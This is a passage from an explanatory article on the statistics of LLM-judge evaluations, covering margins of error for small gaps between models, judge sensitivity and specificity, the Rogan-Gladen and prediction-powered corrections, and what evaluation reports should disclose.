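Large values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give a narrow peak, so people should agree. Values below 1 give a U-shaped curve, with most people at one extreme or the other.

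ORCA's predicted means had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the average human ratings, at least as high as those of the language-model judges in the comparison. This correlation covers only the means, so it doesn't show that ORCA predicts disagreement well.

Some of the human disagreement also came from faulty questions and reference answers. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.76 to 0.82 after experts reviewed the questions that raters had flagged and removed the unreliable ratings. In the remaining data, 17.7% of the answers still had ratings with a variance above 1.0, which Sedláček and colleagues attribute to real ambiguity. But each answer had fewer than three ratings on average, so one careless rater could also produce a variance that high. For example, two ratings of 5 and one of 3 give a variance of 1.3.

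A Beta curve also can't represent every kind of disagreement. It can have two peaks only if they are at the ends of the scale, so it doesn't fit the Thai examiners' split between about 1.5 and 7 points out of 10. A rough prediction of the spread of scores could still help an evaluator decide which answers to send to several human graders.

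## When is a small difference between two models real?

A small gap between two scores needs checking because judges make errors. Suppose two models explain the answers to the same 500 questions, and a judge accepts 71% of model A's explanations and 69% of model B's. Model A may be better, but the 2-point gap could also come from the choice of questions, chance in one run, or a judge that wrongly rejects more of model B's explanations.

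These errors need different remedies. If $D$ is the true gap, the reported gap is

$$\hat D = D + (b_A - b_B) + e, \qquad \text{Var}(e) = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{nk}$$

Here $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the judge's average errors on the two models, and $e$ is the error due to chance. Each model answers each of the $n$ questions $k$ times, and the judge gives a new verdict on each answer. The variance $\sigma_q^2$ comes from differences between questions, and $\sigma_r^2$ from differences between runs on the same question.

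| Source of error | With more questions | With more reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Shrinks | Stays |
| Chance in the answers and verdicts | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Judge's unequal errors on the two models | Stays | Stays |

### How many questions a 2-point gap needs

Suppose the judge gives the two models different verdicts on 15% of the questions. For A to lead by 2 points, the judge must accept only A's answer on 8.5% of the questions and only B's on 6.5%. Counting these as +1 and −1, and the remaining questions as 0, the variance of the difference on one question is $0.15 - 0.02^2$. The 95% margin of error on the gap is then

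$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15 - 0.02^2}{500}} = 0.034$$

or 3.4 points. The gap could be anywhere from −1.4 to 5.4 points, so the evaluation doesn't show which model is better.

An evaluation of this size would usually miss a real 2-point gap. Its power, the probability of detecting a gap that exists, is only about 21%. Reaching the customary 80% takes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(0.15 - 0.02^2)}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}900$$

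questions. Halving the gap roughly quadruples this number, so a 1-point gap would need nearly 12,000 questions, while a 4-point gap would need only about 730.

These figures assume that both models answer the same questions. If each model had its own 500 questions, the margin would be about 5.7 points, because one set could happen to be easier. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a similar example with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems, their scores must differ by 11 points to be significantly different when the analysis compares only overall scores, but by 8 points when it compares results problem by problem.

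The 15% in the example may be too low. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two models' scores on one question is usually close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is a model's accuracy. At 70% accuracy the variance is 0.21, which means the models get different verdicts on about 21% of the questions and the margin is 4.0 points.

Rerunning the models can help when no more questions are available. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that differences between questions typically contributed less than a fifth of the variance in the gap between two models. If they contributed exactly a fifth in the example, ten runs would reduce the margin from 3.4 points to 1.8. Each run needs new answers from both models, because rerunning only the judge on the old answers, as Ayyagari did, does not reduce the random variation in the answers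 themselves. Using 5,000 different questions would require as many answers as ten runs of 500 and would reduce the margin further, to 1.1 points.

The same method works for rubric scores between 0 and 1. The evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and uses the standard deviation of these differences. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the margin for 500 questions is 2.2 points. The sample size is still the number of questions. With ten criteria per question, the judge gives each model 5,000 verdicts, but one misunderstanding can affect several criteria. Treating the verdicts as independent could make the margin too narrow by a factor of up to about 3.

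### A gap that more questions cannot remove

More questions don't help if the judge's errors differ between the models. A judged pass rate includes correct answers that the judge accepts and wrong answers that it accepts. If a model's true accuracy is $\theta$, and the judge has sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$ on its answers, the judged pass rate is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

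Suppose both models are right 70% of the time, and the judge rejects 90% of each model's wrong answers. It accepts 92% of model A's correct answers and 95% of model B's, perhaps because the key lists more of the forms that B uses. The judged pass rates are

$$A: \; 0.70 \times 0.92 + 0.30 \times 0.10 = 0.674$$

$$B: \; 0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.10 = 0.695$$

Model B's false lead stays at 2.1 points however many questions the models answer, and more questions only make it look more certain. If the models answer the 2,900 questions from the earlier calculation and get different verdicts on 15% of them, B's lead has about an 83% chance of being statistically significant.

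The difference in sensitivity, 92% versus 95%, is also hard to detect. A study would need about 1,500 human-marked answers from each model to have an 80% chance of finding it.

If the judge has the same error rates on both models, it makes a real gap look smaller. Subtracting one pass rate from the other gives

$$p_A - p_B = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

The factor $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. With a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 90%, J is 0.82, and a true gap of 2 points appears as 1.6 points.

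### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula for the pass rate can be solved for the true accuracy:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is using an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026; first released November 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

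One of their simulated judges has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. If it accepts 66% of a model's answers, the corrected accuracy is (0.66 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60, or 60%. Like the HumorBench judge, this one overrates weaker models, here those with a true accuracy below 75%, and underrates stronger ones.

The corrected score is less certain than the raw one, because the error rates are themselves estimates. With $n$ judged answers, and a calibration set of $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ wrong answers, the variance is approximately

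$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

Suppose the judge graded 1,000 answers, and humans labeled 100 answers as correct and 100 as wrong for calibration. The raw score is 66%, with a narrow margin of 2.9 points that excludes the true score of 60%. The corrected score is 60%, with a margin of 9.7 points. Judging unlimited answers would only reduce that margin to 8.4 points, because the calibration set is small.

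In this example, human marks alone would be better than using the judge. If humans marked 200 randomly chosen answers from the model, their average would have a margin of 6.8 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge does better than the same number of human marks. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and the requirement is higher for very strong or very weak models. None of the seven judges they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges.

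Lee and colleagues also tested whether the correction improves rankings. They ranked six older chatbots by human votes, then repeatedly split the votes at random into a calibration set and a test set. The table shows how often the judge's scores on the test set reproduced the whole human ranking.

| Judge | Share of votes used for calibration | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
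| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The correction helped the two judges whose raw rankings were usually wrong. GPT-4.1's raw ranking was usually right, and correcting it with a small calibration set added more error than it removed. The closest chatbots were about 6 points apart in the human votes, so the correction could reverse even a gap three times as large as the one in the example.

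### One calibration set for two models

The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the calibration answers as on the answers it is scoring. If this holds, developers could measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new model, which would save a lot of human marking.

Sharing a calibration set has a simple effect on the gap between two models. Both corrected scores use the same $q_0$ and $J$, so subtracting one from the other leaves

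$$\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_B = \frac{p_A - p_B}{J}$$

Correcting both models with the same error rates only divides the raw gap by J. If J is positive, this can't change which model leads, and it makes a false gap larger. In the example with two equally accurate models, using model A's error rates for both increases B's false lead from 2.1 points to 2.6. Correcting each model with its own error rates would give 70% for both.

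Fiedler tested this on real answers in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (May 2026). Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, and wrote out their reasoning. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler took the true marks from the benchmark's answer key and used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest as the test set.

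In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6% and Qwen's was 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 points for Gemma. The table shows the estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals. The first row for the prediction-powered method (explained below) uses as many calibration labels as the shared correction, and the second row uses twice as many.

| Method | Mistral Large | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
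| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| Prediction-powered, each model's own labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |
| Prediction-powered, twice the labels | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | 13.3 (8.1 to 18.5) |

With shared calibration, the estimate put Qwen, the worse model, far ahead, and the interval excluded zero. Qwen already led in the raw scores, and dividing by J made this false lead 2.6 times as large with Mistral Large and 1.9 times as large with Gemma 4 31B. Using separate calibration sets removed the false certainty, but the intervals became too wide to be useful.

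Both judges accepted more of Qwen's correct answers than Gemma 3's. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's and 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 4 31B accepted 97.5% and 74.6%, so it didn't favour its own family. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's, hardly better than guessing. Since both judges accepted the same low share of Gemma 3's correct answers, the cause may be something about how that model wrote its reasoning.

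Some of these rejections may also have been justified. Fiedler counted an answer as correct if its final letter matched the key, but a model can reach the right letter by faulty reasoning. Rejecting such an answer would lower a judge's measured sensitivity in this study, although it would be the right decision when grading explanations.

Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models before using one calibration set for both. In biology, J clearly differed, which was a reason not to share the set. In mathematics, the difference was too small to detect in the calibration set, and its intervals included zero with both judges, but it still made the shared correction give a false result. The true gap was 0.3 points in Gemma's favour, while the corrected gaps were −8.9 and −5.7, with intervals that excluded zero.

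Comparing J between models can also fail to show that the judge is more lenient with one of them. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of model A's correct answers and rejects 85% of its wrong ones, but accepts 95% of model B's correct answers and rejects 80% of its wrong ones. J is 0.75 for both. If both models are right 70% of the time, B still appears 5 points better, and the shared correction increases this to 6.7 points. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would reveal the difference in leniency.

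### Using human marks on each model's own answers

In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, humans and the judge both mark a small random sample of the model's own answers. As with Sunkavalli's anchor essays, the evaluator then subtracts the judge's average error on this sample from the judge's average mark on the remaining answers.

Suppose the judge accepts 66% of 1,000 answers that no human has marked. On another 200 answers from the same model, humans accept 61% and the judge accepts 64%. The judge's rate is 3 points higher than the human rate on this sample, so we subtract 3 points from 66% to get an estimate of 63%. This method doesn't require separate estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and it also works for partial credit.

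A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge contributes:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{rest}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average human mark on the sample, and the two $\hat p$ values are the judge's averages on the unmarked answers and on the sample. The estimate equals the human average when $\lambda$ is 0 and the basic method's estimate when $\lambda$ is 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate in the example is 0.61 + 0.5 × (0.66 − 0.64), or 62%. The evaluator chooses $\lambda$ to minimize the uncertainty.

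This explains why the method held up better in Fiedler's study. When the judge is poor, $\lambda$ moves towards 0, and the estimate relies on the human marks. The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by J, so it becomes unstable when J is small. Fiedler also showed that the advantage depends on having labels for each model. If PPI++ uses one model's labels to estimate another's accuracy, $\lambda$ must equal 1/J to avoid bias, and the formula becomes the Rogan-Gladen correction.

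The PPI++ estimates in biology had the right sign but were about three times too large, and three of the four intervals missed the true gap. Both judges' estimates used the same split of the questions, so a calibration set that happened to favour Gemma could explain all three misses. In mathematics, law and engineering, every PPI++ interval contained both the true gap and zero, so PPI++ correctly left the small gaps unresolved.

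In law, Mistral Large's raw scores put the two models 2.5 points apart, almost exactly the true gap of 2.6. This was luck, because the judge accepted most of both models' wrong answers and overrated them by nearly the same amount. A correct gap on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the judge will measure the gap correctly on another.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that even the basic prediction-powered estimate has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the judge is imperfect and the samples are large. They also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used 10% of the votes for calibration and calculated 90% intervals for Claude's win rate. The intervals were on average 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76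 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen. In some comparisons, the intervals from uncorrected scores missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits.

The judges contributed very little to these results. The calibration sets had only about 41 to 49 votes, and those votes alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide. A better judge saves more human work. If the judge has a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 90%, and the model is right 70% of the time, 200 human marks combined with the judge give about the same precision as 560 human marks alone. Even then, the gap between two such models would have a margin of error of 5.4 points if the human-marked answers came from different questions. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take about 1,440 human marks per model.

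The human-marked answers must also be a random sample of the answers in the evaluation. Adding extra wrong answers to measure specificity better changes the sample's share of correct answers, which biases prediction-powered estimates. Lee and colleagues showed that this doesn't affect the Rogan-Gladen correction, provided the judge's error rates stay the same, an assumption that prediction-powered estimates don't need.

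Recent work tries to relax these requirements. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) covers evaluations that use earlier votes to choose which models to compare next, where most prediction-powered methods don't apply. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) covers new models that have no human marks. It uses features such as answer length to estimate how each judge departs from human preferences, then applies these estimates to the new model. This can work only if the features capture what the judge treats differently about the new model.

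### Neighbouring ranks on a German benchmark

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, June 2026) measured the uncertainty of a whole leaderboard. The benchmark tests 39 models on tasks for the German public sector, such as summarising official documents and answering questions about them. GPT-4o mini scores the models' outputs on measures such as factual correctness.

Dalerci and colleagues had a language-model judge grade 200 examples per task ten times, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed. The 95% intervals for the average scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers note that these widths are comparable to typical gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking. In question answering, for example, the 39 models' scores ran from 0.49 to 0.70, so neighbouring models differed by less than 0.006 on average.

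The choice of examples added more uncertainty. Dalerci and colleagues resampled the examples and counted how many of the 38 pairs of neighbouring models had intervals that didn't overlap. They found seven in summarisation, two in question answering and one in topic extraction. In question answering, the intervals of 15 other models overlapped the leader's. They therefore recommend reading the rankings as broad tiers.

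Treating two models as different only when their confidence intervals don't overlap probably misses some real differences. If two independent scores each have a margin of 3 points, the intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are more than 6 points apart, but a gap of about 4.2 points is already significant. All the models also answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question could separate still more pairs.

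The count also depends on how the benchmark combines its datasets. It weights them equally, so a specialised set of 40 documents counts as much as a public set of more than 800. Weighting by size would make the intervals 56% to 68% narrower and reduce the top group in question answering from 16 models to 4. It would also make the score depend less on the documents written for German public administration, which were the reason for building the benchmark.

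When GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 graded the same answers, scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between runs of one judge. The intervals from the ten reruns don't include the variation between judges.

### The right order with the wrong distance

A judge can rank answers correctly and still exaggerate the gap between them. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, September 2026) studied code from a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code from compiled software. Decompiled code is hard to follow, so Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote it with clearer names and comments. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated both versions from 1 to 5 without being told which was which. One person who didn't know the study's hypotheses rated 20 of the same pairs.

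The judge and the person ranked the code similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.77 for overall usefulness, but they disagreed about how much the rewriting had helped.

| Quality | Improvement, human | Improvement, judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 2.55 | 3.55 | 1.4 |
| Structure | 0.60 | 1.35 | 2.3 |
| Comments | 3.45 | 3.85 | 1.1 |
| Overall usefulness | 1.25 | 3.45 | 2.8 |

Most of the disagreement about overall usefulness was over the original code, which the person rated 3.00 and the judge 1.30. The person rated the rewritten code 4.25 and the judge rated it 4.75. Because the two agreed much more closely on good code than on bad code, dividing every gap from this judge by 2.8 would be a mistake. That ratio is little help in estimating the gap between two good models.

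Asjad doesn't conclude that the judge was wrong. The human rater was a volunteer who had never analysed compiled software and, when some pairs were repeated, gave the same rating only 25% of the time. Still, a rank correlation would have hidden the disagreement, so calibrating a judge should also include comparing the size of the gaps.

The study also shows how a small effect can disappear with more data. One test measured whether removing hints about data types made the model's variable names less like the original ones. The effect was 0.054 and nominally significant (p = 0.021) with 12 textbook functions, but −0.005 with all 25. When Asjad reran another part of the study with identical inputs, the main conclusions stayed the same, but the smallest effect that part could reliably detect rose by 44%.

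### What a report must disclose

Fiedler gives a seven-point checklist for reporting judge-based evaluations. For a small difference between two models, its requirements and the other results here lead to the following list:

- The number of questions, whether both models answered the same ones, and how often the judge's verdicts on them differed.
- The gap with a confidence interval, and which sources of error the interval includes: the choice of questions, new answers from the models, reruns of the judge or the calibration set.
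- The judge's exact version, prompt, rubric and reference answers, and whether they were the same for both models.
- The judge's sensitivity and specificity on each model's answers, with intervals. For partial credit, the average error on each model takes their place.
- The number of human-marked answers, how the researchers chose them, and whether they come from both models.
- Both the raw and the corrected gap, with the name of the correction.
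- The number of models and evaluator settings the researchers tried. Among ten equally good models there are 45 pairs, and about two would differ significantly by chance.

If the interval includes zero, the report should say that the evaluation didn't find a clear difference between the models. Fiedler also warns against choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result. When the judge is poor or treats the models differently, the report should make a weaker claim.

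Without human marks, researchers can still report how much the judge's error rates would have to differ between the two models to explain the whole gap. If both models have a true accuracy of 70% and the judge's specificity is the same for both, a 2.9-point difference in its sensitivity (0.02/0.70) is enough to produce a 2-point gap. In Fiedler's biology test, the difference in sensitivity was more than 20 points with both judges.
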